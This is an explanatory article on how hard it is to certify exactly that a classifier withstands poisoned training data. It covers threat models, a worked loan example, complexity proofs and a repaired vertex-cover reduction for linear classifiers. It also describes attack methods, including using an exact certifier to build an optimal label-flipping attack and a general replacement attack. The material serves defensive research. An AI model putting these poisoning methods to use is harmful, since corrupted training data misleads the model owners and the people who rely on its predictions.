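# How hard it is to certify exactly that a model withstands poisoned training data

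## What a certificate against poisoned training data states

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. An attacker alters part of the training data, the model's owner trains on the altered data without noticing, and the finished model gives the answer the attacker wanted. A few changes can be enough. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked with a public collection of handwritten digits and found a "0" that a linear classifier could take for a "4" after a change to just two training labels out of thousands. (A linear classifier adds up weighted features and goes by the sign of the total.)

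A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a bounded number of training examples alters a prediction. It covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within those limits. Many other defences try to find and remove suspicious examples before training. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences mostly rely on rules of thumb, and that attackers who adapt to the rules have got round them. Steinhardt and colleagues started the work on certificates in 2017 with bounds on a model's overall error under poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) produced the first certificates for individual predictions.

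Each such proof guarantees that the prediction survives up to a stated number of changes to the training data, and ideally that number is the largest for which the guarantee is true. Depending on the model and on what the attacker may do, computing this largest number can be as quick as counting or take impractically long.

### The learner and the attacker

A training set contains $n$ examples. Each example consists of features, such as the pixel values of an image, and a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. A learner turns the training set into a classifier, which assigns a label to a test input $x$ that was not in the training set.

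The definitions below assume a deterministic learner, meaning that the same training set always yields the same classifier. Real training is rarely deterministic, since a neural network starts from random weights and processes its data in random order. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) fixes both, so its guarantees hold only for the random seed used. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) also fixes the randomness by default and lets the attacker know it. It also defines a weaker attacker, who must choose the poisoned data before the learner draws fresh random numbers, so the natural guarantee against that attacker is a probability.

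A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. It sets a *poisoning budget*, which is the largest number of training examples the attacker may change, add or delete, and the kinds of change allowed. The mildest kind in common use is the label flip, which switches an example's label to another class and leaves its features alone. Gupta and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because labels often come from outside sources and already contain many mistakes, while features are harder to tamper with. Gao and colleagues also list deletion, insertion, and replacement of an example by any other. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of replacement. In a bounded change, the attacker may shift each feature of a chosen example by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. In an arbitrary substitution, the new example need not resemble the old one but must lie in a bounded region, such as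 the range of valid pixel values.

A label flip is a special case of replacement, so a certificate against five replacements also holds against five flips, but not vice versa. Whether the attacker can reorder the data also matters for a learner that trains on one batch at a time. Gao and colleagues let the attacker shuffle the poisoned set, while Sosnin and colleagues keep every altered example in its original place in the training run.

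With the threat model settled, write $\mathcal{A}_b(S)$ for all the training sets that an attacker with budget $b$ can make out of the clean set $S$, and $L(S)(x)$ for the label that the learner $L$, trained on $S$, gives to $x$. The *minimum attack size* is the smallest number of permitted changes that alters the prediction:

$$m(x) = \min\{\, b : L(S')(x) \neq L(S)(x) \text{ for some } S' \in \mathcal{A}_b(S) \,\}.$$

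If no number of changes can alter the prediction, $m(x)$ is infinite. A *certified radius* is any number of changes proved unable to alter the prediction. The *exact radius*, $m(x) - 1$, is the largest number of changes that cannot alter it.

### Twelve loans

Suppose a lender has records of twelve past loans. Nine went to salaried borrowers, who all repaid, and three went to self-employed borrowers, who all defaulted. The lender splits the records into three piles, each with three salaried records and one self-employed record, and builds a crude classifier from each pile. For a new applicant, each classifier predicts the more common label among its pile's records of the same employment type, or "repaid" if there is a tie or no such record. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three. Such a model is called an *ensemble*, and the individual classifiers are its *base classifiers*.

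Ann, who is salaried, applies for a loan. All three base classifiers vote "repaid". Ben is self-employed, and all three vote "default".

If the attacker can flip labels, overturning Ann's prediction requires changing the votes of two of the three base classifiers. Each of those votes rests on three "repaid" labels, so changing one vote takes two flips. Ann's minimum attack size is therefore four, and her exact radius is three. Overturning Ben's prediction also requires changing two votes, but each of his votes depends on a single record, so two flips are enough and his exact radius is one.

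The statement "Ann's prediction survives any three label flips" is a *pointwise certificate*, a guarantee for the prediction on one test input. If three is the most flips her prediction can survive, a method that certifies only two is cautious but still *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that an allowed attack could change. A method that certifies four is unsound, and harmful because the lender would rely on it. An *exact* method, which Sosnin and colleagues call "sound and complete", always returns the true minimum attack size. Exact certificates are useful because they let researchers compare how robust different model designs are, as Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. With a loose method, a difference in certified radius between two designs may come from the method rather than the designs.

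An auditor who sees only the votes sees a 3–0 count for both Ann and Ben. The auditor therefore has to make the *unit-cost assumption*, the worst case in which one changed example gives the attacker full control of the base classifier trained on it. Each captured vote narrows the lead by two, so the certified radius is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for how the ensemble breaks ties. Here the radius is one, which is exact for Ben but two below the true radius for Ann. No method that uses only the vote count could certify a larger radius for Ann, because Ben has the same count and two flips overturn his prediction. Such a certificate is *tight given the votes*, meaning that it is the best guarantee obtainable from the ensemble's votes alone, though the model's true radius may be larger.

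A lender with many applicants may care less about Ann's prediction than about how much damage one poisoned data set can do. A *collective certificate* bounds how many predictions in a test set a single poisoned training set can change at once. With a budget of four flips, the attacker can overturn Ann's prediction or Ben's, but the two predictions depend on different records, and overturning both takes six flips. So for a budget of four or five flips, the collective certificate guarantees that at most one of the two predictions changes. Adding up the pointwise results can't rule out that both change.

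These figures are all for label flips. Other threat models give other answers from the same twelve records, assuming that an attacker who inserts a record can choose its pile:

| Permitted change | Minimum attack size, Ann | Minimum attack size, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 4 | 2 |
| Deletions | none succeeds | 2 |
| Insertions | 8 | 2 |

Deletions cannot hurt Ann because only "repaid" labels would remain. To hurt her with insertions, an attacker must outnumber the three good records in each of two piles, which takes four insertions per pile, or eight in total. The radius therefore depends on the threat model and means very little when quoted without it.

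The number reported can also differ by one between papers, depending on the convention. Gupta and colleagues report the minimum attack size and note that others subtract one. In Gao and colleagues' formal definition, a learner may attach the number $b$ to a prediction if the minimum attack size is at least $b$, so Ann would get a four.

A certificate guarantees only that the poisoner did not determine the prediction, not that the prediction is right. Ann may well default despite a certified prediction that she will repay. Gao and colleagues require the guarantee to hold whether or not the predicted label is correct. They measure correctness and certification together as the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and certifies at a given budget.

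### Trying every altered training set

Retraining on every permitted training set gives exact answers for any deterministic learner and any finite list of permitted changes. The procedure starts with every training set that has one change, then moves to those with two, then three, until a retrained model gives a different prediction. This is easy for the loans, since confirming that Ann's prediction survives three flips takes 298 retrainings, and there are only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to label the records.

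With 1,000 training examples and two classes, the number of ways to flip exactly ten labels is

$$\binom{1000}{10} = \frac{1000!}{10!\;990!} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}.$$

At one millisecond per retraining, and most models take longer, the job would take about $8 \times 10^{12}$ years, roughly six hundred times the age of the universe. A million computers would reduce that to eight million years, but allowing an eleventh flip would multiply the work by 90. With ten classes instead of two, each flipped label can take nine other values, which multiplies the work for ten flips by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Many data sets are also larger than 1,000 examples. If the attacker may shift continuous features, there is no finite list of cases to check.

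The slowness of this one method doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Ann's case doesn't require 298 retrainings, because we can count the flips that each base classifier needs and add the two smallest of the three counts. The same arithmetic would work on a million records. Complexity theory can help to answer whether such a shortcut exists for a given model and threat model, but we first need some of its vocabulary.

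### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so "what is the minimum attack size?" becomes "is there an attack with at most $k$ changes?" Little is lost, because anyone who can answer the yes-or-no question for every $k$ can find the minimum by binary search, which takes about ten questions for 1,000 labels.

The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists treat polynomial time as "fast". The class *NP* contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed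 list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Without the list, there are far too many groups to try, and according to Fortnow nobody knows a significantly faster way. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check a yes answer by solving the problem again in polynomial time.

*coNP* is the class of problems in which every no answer has a short proof. Some problems, such as deciding whether a number is prime, are in both NP and coNP. A factor is an obvious short proof that a number isn't prime, and mathematicians have had a less obvious short proof for primes since the mid-1970s. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that three computer scientists at Kanpur showed in 2002 that the problem is also in P. So a long failure to find a fast algorithm is weak evidence that none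 exists.

Reductions give better evidence that a problem is hard. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem *into* it. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP itself. *coNP-complete* is defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP. The Facebook problem, with the size of the group as part of the input, is NP-complete, and so are tens of thousands of others, all reducible to one another. A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and P would equal NP.

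Whether P equals NP is still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that it is now the biggest open problem in mathematics, that he believes the classes differ, and that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ, which researchers had long regarded as an easier first step towards settling P versus NP. After that result, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said he was 96% confident that P and NP differ and declined to guess when a proof might come.

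One result from the same autumn does change what a hardness proof implies. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor. That grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$ but still much faster than any polynomial. The algorithm doesn't help at ordinary sizes. With 1,000 variables, logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of one, the exponent is about 1,050, while trying every assignment takes $2^{1000}$ steps. A proof of NP-completeness therefore rules out a polynomial-time method for all instances, unless P equals NP. It does not establish that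 the time must be exponential, and a particular data set may still be easy.

### Attacks have short proofs

The question "is there an attack on this prediction with at most $k$ changes?" is in NP if retraining takes polynomial time. When the answer is yes, the poisoned training set is a short proof, because anyone can count the changes, retrain, and look at the prediction. If training is itself an intractable optimisation, this check is no longer fast and the question may fall outside NP. Gupta and colleagues use this argument for linear classifiers, in a version of the problem where an attack succeeds if some linear classifier fits all the poisoned labels and gives the test input the attacker's label. They then show that this version is NP-complete by a reduction from vertex cover, a classic graph problem.

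Certification is the opposite problem of deciding whether the prediction is safe against *every* set of at most $k$ changes. If the answer is no, the poisoned data is again a short proof, which puts certification in coNP. If the answer is yes, no comparable proof is known. A thousand failed attacks don't show that the next one will fail, and checking every possible attack takes the $10^{23}$ retrainings of the brute-force method. Strictly speaking, the problem that papers call NP-complete is the search for an attack, and the matching certification problem is coNP-complete. If every true certificate for such a model had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

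This is a statement about all instances together, but a single instance can still have a short proof. Ann's certificate does, because two votes must change and each change requires two flips. Much of the work on certification is finding models or bounds that allow this kind of argument.

The same imbalance appears in other searches for a best solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of length 855,597 in March 2003, and anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units only in May 2004, when they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. In poisoning, a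 successful attack corresponds to the route, since it shows that the minimum attack size is no larger than that attack. A certified radius corresponds to the proved limit, since the minimum must be at least one more than the radius. The minimum is known exactly when the successful attack is one larger than the certified radius.

Although the two answers need different proofs, a fast exact method for either question would settle both, because "is there an attack with at most $k$ changes?" and "is the prediction safe?" always have opposite answers. With two classes and label flips, the method could also be used to construct an attack. The attacker first finds the minimum attack size $m$, then goes through the labels one at a time, flipping each and computing the minimum again. If the minimum drops by one, that label belongs to a smallest attack and stays flipped. Otherwise the attacker restores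 it. After one pass through the data, with at most $n$ such queries, the flipped labels form a smallest possible attack. An exact certifier that runs on any training set is therefore also an optimal poisoning tool. A certifier that is sound but not exact need not be one. The auditor who certifies one flip for Ann doesn't learn which labels to attack, or that an attack would take four flips.

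## Where the difficulty comes from

An attacker who wants the smallest successful attack has to choose among a vast number of sets of examples. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) counts about $10^{141}$ training sets that result from removing up to 50 examples from a data set of handwritten ones and sevens. The number of sets alone doesn't make exact certification hard, because for some models the best attack can be found just by sorting. Certification becomes hard when the effect of one change depends on the others, or when the learner solves an optimisation problem of its own each time the attacker alters the data.

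### Choosing a subset is easy when changes add up

Suppose a classifier predicts +1 when a score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The clean training set gives the test input a score $s > 0$, and changing example $i$ lowers the score by a fixed amount $d_i$, whatever else the attacker changes. After the attacker changes a set $A$ of examples, the score is

$$s - \sum_{i \in A} d_i.$$

No set of $k$ changes can lower the score by more than the sum of the $k$ largest drops. The minimum attack size is therefore the number of drops, added from largest to smallest, that it takes for the sum to exceed the score $s$. If the score is 10 and the drops are 6, 3, 3, 2 and 1, two changes remove at most 9 and three can remove 12, so the minimum is three. Adding 10,000 examples with drops below 3 would create over a hundred billion new sets of three but would not change the minimum.

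The same method works when the attacker can shift features continuously, provided one can compute the worst single change to each example. It also requires every change to count equally toward the attacker's limit. If some changes counted more than others, the attacker would have to solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

The problem is also easy in theory when the budget is small and fixed. With two classes, trying every set of at most $k$ label flips takes no more than about $n^k$ retrainings, which is polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is constant. Checking whether a prediction survives any three flips is therefore in P for every learner that trains in polynomial time, and hardness proofs have to let the budget grow with the input. The search can still be too slow in practice. With 1,000 examples and a millisecond per retraining, trying every set of three flips takes about 46 hours,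 and trying every set of five takes about 260 years.

### When changes interact

In Ann's loan application from the previous section, label flips interact mildly. If the attacker flips one label in each of two piles, all three base classifiers still vote "repaid", but if both flips fall in the same pile, one vote changes. The effect of a flip on the vote count therefore depends on where the other flips fall. Her case stays easy because flips interact only within a pile, so the number of flips needed to change one vote doesn't depend on flips in other piles.

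Interactions across the whole training set can make certification hard, even if they are only between pairs of examples. This happens with a learner built around the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The training set has one example per user, the features list that user's friends, and every label starts at +1. The learner counts the pairs of friends who are both labeled −1. If there are at least 44,850 such pairs, it predicts −1 for every input, and otherwise +1.

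Training this learner is fast because it only involves counting. But an attacker with 300 flips can produce 44,850 pairs only by picking 300 people who are all friends with each other, so an exact certifier would also solve the Facebook problem of whether such a group exists. Sorting the flips by their individual effects doesn't help, because no single flip creates a pair and all of them look equally worthless at the start.

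Theorists widely believe that no algorithm finds $k$ mutual friends in time $f(k)$ times a fixed power of $n$, for any function $f$ (Froese and Hertrich, 2024, *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*). If they are right, this example also shows that no exact method for learners of this kind can avoid an exponent that grows with the budget, as in $n^k$.

### A learner that evaluates formulas

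If the only requirement on the learner is that it trains in polynomial time, certification can be as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof turns a logical formula with variables $v_1, \dots, v_n$ into a training set with $n$ examples. The features of example $i$ contain the number $i$ and the full text of the formula. Its label is +1 if $v_i$ is true and −1 if $v_i$ is false.

The learner reads the formula from the features and the truth values from the labels, and checks whether those values satisfy the formula. If they do, it returns a classifier that predicts +1 for every input. If not, it returns one that always predicts −1. All labels start at −1, and the attacker may flip as many as they like. For example, take

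$$(v_1 \lor v_2) \land (\lnot v_1 \lor v_3) \land (\lnot v_2 \lor v_3).$$

When every variable is false, the first bracket is false and the prediction is −1. Flipping the label of $v_1$ alone makes the first bracket true but the second false, while flipping $v_3$ alone leaves the first bracket false. Flipping both labels makes the whole formula true and changes the prediction to +1, so the minimum attack size is two.

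An attack exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. (If the all-false assignment might already satisfy it, one adds a variable and requires it to be true.) The prediction is therefore safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so certification is coNP-hard. Because this learner is fast, certification is also in coNP, which makes it coNP-complete.

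The problem is just as hard when the attacker may flip only 1% of the labels instead of any number of them. The proof extends to this case by adding, for each variable, 99 dummy examples that the learner ignores.

This learner is impractical, and the proof depends on its ability to compute anything from the labels. Unless P equals NP, there is no universal certifier, meaning a fast program that returns the exact radius for any fast learner. This result does not settle the question for each ordinary model, such as a majority vote or a linear classifier, which responds to labels in a much more limited way and may be unable to imitate a formula. Proving that an ordinary model is hard to certify requires finding training data on which its normal behaviour reproduces a known hard problem. Gupta and colleagues do this for linear classifiers, but certifying a linear regression against deleted examples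 needs a separate proof.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Most learners choose their parameters $\theta$ by minimising a loss on the training data. If $y$ is the clean prediction, +1 or −1, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's score for the test input, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{S' \in \mathcal{A}_b(S),\ \theta} \; y\, f_\theta(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathrm{Loss}(\theta', S').$$

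The attack succeeds if this minimum is negative. Problems that have one optimisation as a constraint of another are called *bilevel programs*. Mohgaonkar and colleagues formulate label flipping against a kernel classifier this way and trace most of the computation to the inner problem. They show that with strong enough regularisation, the inner solution is the same for every labelling, and the remaining problem can be solved by sorting.

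Nesting one optimisation problem inside another can make the result hard to solve even when there are no subsets to choose. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, is in P, but nesting one linear program inside another gives an NP-complete problem. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* that the problem remains NP-complete even when the outer program sets only one continuous variable.

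That problem is still in NP, and so is an attack problem if the learner's output is quick to check. The short proof consists of the attacker's choice and the resulting model, and the checker must confirm that the learner would return that model. When the inner problem is intractable, this check is no longer quick. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that bilevel linear programs with whole-number variables at both levels are complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class one level above NP. If the number of inner variables is fixed, the inner problem can be solved in polynomial time and the bilevel problem is only NP-complete.

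*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) defines the classes NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ by their quantifiers. A problem is in NP if a yes answer means that *there is* some $y_1$ that passes a fast check. It is in $\Sigma_2^p$ if a yes answer means that *there is* some $y_1$ such that *for every* $y_2$ a fast check succeeds. Whether an exact loss minimiser can be poisoned is a question of the second form, because a yes answer means that *there is* a poisoned training set, and a model that mislabels the input $x$, such that *every* other model has at least as high a loss on that set.

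Exact loss minimisation is intractable even for tiny neural networks. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU. A ReLU is a unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If a single ReLU can fit the data perfectly, finding it is easy, but with two or more ReLUs the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Froese and Hertrich proved that exact loss minimisation for ReLU networks stays NP-hard with only two input features.

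Poisoning an exactly trained network may well be harder than anything in NP, but the theorems on bilevel programs don't prove it. Bolte and colleagues show that bilevel programs are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even when both objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and each inner variable ranges over an interval. Their proof constructs polynomials specifically for the reduction, much like the formula-evaluating learner, so a network's loss function would need its own reduction. Such a reduction would matter in practice because, as *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) points out, no integer program of polynomial size can describe a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal.

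This particular difficulty doesn't arise in practice, because nobody trains a network to the exact optimum. Gradient descent with a fixed random seed and a fixed number of steps takes polynomial time, so anyone can check a proposed attack by repeating the run. The attack problem is then in NP, even if finding the true minimum of the loss is hard.

Another drawback of defining the learner as an exact minimiser is that several models may share the lowest loss. Bolte and colleagues distinguish an optimistic version of the problem, in which the outer player gets the most favourable of these models, from a pessimistic one. Without a stated rule for choosing among the models, a sound certificate must assume that the attacker chooses. This makes certification pointless for large networks. Froese and Hertrich note that a two-layer network with at least $n$ hidden ReLUs can fit any $n$ distinct points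 exactly. A network with one more hidden unit than there are training points can therefore fit both the clean training set and a wrong label for the test input, so the minimum attack size is zero.

### Hardness does not stop an attacker

A proof that finding an optimal attack is hard in the worst case does not give the defender the kind of security that cryptographers get from hard problems. It only rules out a fast method that finds the smallest attack on every instance, and an attacker needs just one attack on one model, which needn't be the smallest.

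Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, give a polynomial-time attack that works against any deterministic polynomial-time learner. The learner trains on $m$ correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. Let $\mu$ be the probability, over this random draw, that the learner gets a particular test input wrong when nobody interferes. For any target $\rho$ between $\mu$ and 1, the attack raises that probability to at least $\rho$ while replacing, on average, at most

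$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m \ln \frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples. The attacker must be able to draw fresh examples, look up their correct labels and run the learner. Every replacement carries a correct label, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

The attacker goes through the examples in order, tracking the chance that the learner will get the test input wrong, given the examples fixed so far and random ones for the rest. It estimates this chance by repeatedly completing the training set at random and retraining. It also sets a threshold $\tau$, of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $\mu$ and $\rho$ are constants. The attacker swaps in the best replacement found for the current example only if some replacement would raise the chance by at least $\tau$, or if keeping the current example would lower it by at least $\tau$.

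On average, each swap gains at least $\tau$ compared with leaving the example alone. The total gain cannot exceed $1-\mu$, so the expected number of swaps is at most about $(1-\mu)/\tau$. The examples that stay each move the chance by less than $\tau$, with no downward drift on average. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on such sequences, therefore makes it unlikely that they lower the chance from $\mu$ to zero. After the last example the chance must be either zero or one, so it is usually one.

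The square root helps the attacker only on large data sets. For a million examples, an initial error chance of 10% and a target of 99%, the bound is about 46,000 replacements, or 4.6% of the data. For 10,000 examples it is about 4,600, nearly half the data, and for 1,000 it exceeds the size of the training set. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improved the bound to order $\sqrt{m \ln(1/(\mu(1-\rho)))}$, so a small initial error chance raises it by only a logarithmic factor.

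Neither attack can break a valid certificate. Both results are about randomly drawn training sets, and they give the attacker little against an input that the learner gets right on nearly every clean draw. They assume the attacker can replace training examples, so they don't carry over to one who can only flip labels. If $\mu$ is a constant, then for most training sets on which the learner is right, some attack succeeds with on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ replacements, so no sound certificate can cover that many.

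In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which computational hardness protects a classifier. Every test input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects inputs whose signature doesn't match. Altered inputs that fool the classifier exist, but finding one requires forging a signature. This protects against tampering with test inputs, not training data, and it requires problems that are hard on randomly generated instances. They also prove that, in their setting, some average-case hardness of this kind is necessary whenever attackers with limited computing time do worse than attackers with unlimited time. An NP-completeness proof doesn't establish this kind of hardness because it concerns only the worst case.

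## Label flips and linear classifiers: an NP-complete problem

A linear classifier has a vector $w$ of weights, one for each feature, and a constant $b$, the bias. It predicts +1 for an input $x$ if $w \cdot x + b \geq 0$, and −1 otherwise. Theorem 1 of Gupta and colleagues states that finding the smallest label-flipping attack on a linear classifier is NP-complete, even though such a model is too simple to evaluate a logical formula hidden in its training data. The theorem is true, but the proof in their November 2025 preprint works only for classifiers without a bias. This gap is easy to close. Older results on learning from noisy labels imply that even a rough approximation of the answer is NP-hard to compute.

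### What the theorem counts

The attacker wants the test input $x_t$ to get the label $y_t$. Gupta and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model will be linear but not how its owner will train it. They therefore define the robustness $r$ as the smallest number of label flips after which *some* linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives $x_t$ the label $y_t$.

Any linear classifier that gives $x_t$ the label $y_t$ will do, provided the attacker flips every training label it disagrees with. So, writing $f_{w,b}$ for the classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$,

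$$r = \min_{w,b}\; \#\{\, i : f_{w,b}(x_i) \neq y_i \,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{w,b}(x_t) = y_t.$$

This number depends on which linear classifiers exist, not on which one a training algorithm returns, so it can be smaller or larger than the minimum attack size for a trained model.

The value of $r$ can be smaller than the number of labels an attacker must flip to fool a particular learner. Suppose there are two training examples with a single feature, a −1 at position 0 and a +1 at position 10, and a test input at 6. A learner that cuts halfway between the classes predicts +1, so an attacker who wants −1 has to flip at least one label. But a cut at 7 also fits both training labels and gives the test input −1, so $r$ is zero.

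The opposite case can occur with 101 examples at positions 1 to 101 whose labels alternate, starting and ending with +1. A crude learner that ignores position and always predicts the more common label produces a linear classifier with zero weight. There are 51 positive and 50 negative labels, so flipping one positive label changes every prediction. Yet no cut matches more than 51 of the 101 labels, so $r$ is at least 50.

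The second example matters more for certification. A lower bound on $r$ only rules out attacks whose poisoned labels the trained classifier fits perfectly, so it isn't a sound certified radius for a learner that tolerates errors on its training data, as most do.

### Checking a proposed attack

The yes-or-no version of the problem asks whether $r$ is at most $k$. The poisoned labels $y'_i$ are again the short proof of a yes answer, but here the checker doesn't retrain a model. Instead it looks for $w$ and $b$ with

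$$w \cdot x_i + b \ge 0 \;\text{ if } y'_i = +1, \qquad w \cdot x_i + b \le -1 \;\text{ if } y'_i = -1,$$

and the same condition for the test input with label $y_t$. Writing "at most −1" instead of "below zero" loses nothing, because multiplying all the weights and the bias by a large enough number pushes every negative score below −1.

These conditions form a linear program, and linear programming is in P, so the problem is in NP. Gupta and colleagues say Gaussian elimination can be used for this step, but it solves equations and can't handle inequalities. The error doesn't affect the result because linear programming can handle them.

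### From vertex cover to poisoned labels

To prove NP-hardness, Gupta and colleagues start from *vertex cover*. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the vertices are junctions, a cover is a set of junctions from which guards can watch every corridor. A triangle needs two guards, since one guard leaves the opposite corridor unwatched. Deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most $k$ vertices is a classic NP-complete problem.

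The reduction turns a graph with $p$ vertices into a training set with $p+1$ features, one for each vertex and one extra. All features are 0 or 1.

- Each vertex $v_i$ becomes an example with a 1 in feature $i$ only and the label −1.
- Each edge between $v_i$ and $v_j$ becomes an example with ones in features $i$, $j$ and the extra feature, and the label +1.
- The test input has a 1 in the extra feature only, and the attacker wants it to get −1.

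The table gives the scores of three classifiers on the training set for the triangle. The weights are in the order $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$, extra.

| Input | Features | Clean label | Weights −1, −1, −1, 3; bias 0 | Weights 3, 3, −1, −1; bias 0 | Weights 5, 5, 5, 5; bias −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| $v_2$ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −5 |
| $v_3$ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
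| Edge $v_1v_2$ | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Edge $v_2v_3$ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Edge $v_1v_3$ | 1, 0, 1, 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Test input | 0, 0, 0, 1 | | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The classifier with weights −1, −1, −1, 3 fits all the clean labels and predicts +1 for the test input. The attacker wants −1, which the classifier with weights 3, 3, −1, −1 predicts. Its predictions for $v_1$ and $v_2$ differ from their clean labels, so the attacker flips those two labels. These two vertices form a vertex cover of the triangle.

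The same method works for any cover of any graph. The attacker flips the labels of the cover's vertices. A linear classifier with no bias, a weight of 3 for each of these vertices and −1 for everything else then fits all the labels. Every edge has at least one end in the cover, so its score is at least $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. The number of flips needed is therefore at most the size of the smallest cover.

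The proof must also show that fewer flips never suffice. Suppose an edge and both of its vertices keep their clean labels. Gupta and colleagues infer from the vertex labels that $w_i$ and $w_j$ are negative. The test input requires $w_{p+1} + b < 0$, so the edge's score $w_i + w_j + w_{p+1} + b$ would also be negative, which contradicts its label. Every edge that keeps its label must therefore have a flipped vertex. Replacing each flipped edge with one of its vertices then gives a vertex cover with no more vertices than the attack has flips.

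### The bias breaks the proof

The weak step is the inference that $w_i$ is negative. A vertex example with label −1 only guarantees $w_i + b < 0$. Gupta and colleagues' definition allows the bias $b$ to be any real number, so $w_i$ can be positive if $b$ is negative.

The last column of the table is a counterexample. With all four weights at 5 and a bias of −10, the classifier fits every clean label and still gives the test input −1. So $r$ is zero for the triangle, although its smallest cover has two vertices. This classifier predicts +1 for inputs with at least two ones. For every graph, vertex examples and the test input have a single 1, and edge examples have three. With a free bias, the construction therefore always gives $r = 0$, so it can't prove anything about covers.

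The printed argument is correct for classifiers whose bias is fixed at zero. To extend it, suppose again that an edge and both of its vertices keep their labels, and write $s = w_i + w_j + w_{p+1}$. The two vertex examples and the test input all have negative scores, and adding them gives $s + 3b < 0$. The edge's label requires $s + b \ge 0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $2b < 0$. The argument can therefore fail only for classifiers with a negative bias, and it can be repaired by making a negative bias require too many label flips.

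The all-zero input has score $b$ for any weights. We add $p+1$ copies of it to the training set, all labeled +1. A classifier with a negative bias misclassifies every copy, so it requires $p+1$ flips, while flipping all $p$ vertex labels is always enough for a successful attack.

In the repaired version, $r$ equals the size of the smallest cover. For the upper bound, the weights stay at 3 and −1 and the bias is set to ½. The vertices outside the cover and the test input then score −½, the all-zero inputs score ½, and every edge scores at least 1½. For the lower bound, a smallest attack has at most $p$ flips, so at least one all-zero copy keeps its label, and any classifier that fits the resulting labels can't have a negative bias. Every edge that keeps its label therefore has a flipped vertex. The flipped vertices, together with one end of each edge whose label was flipped, form a cover with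 no more vertices than there were flips.

This gives ten training examples for the triangle. The classifier with all weights equal to 5 now requires four flips, and the minimum is two, as it should be.

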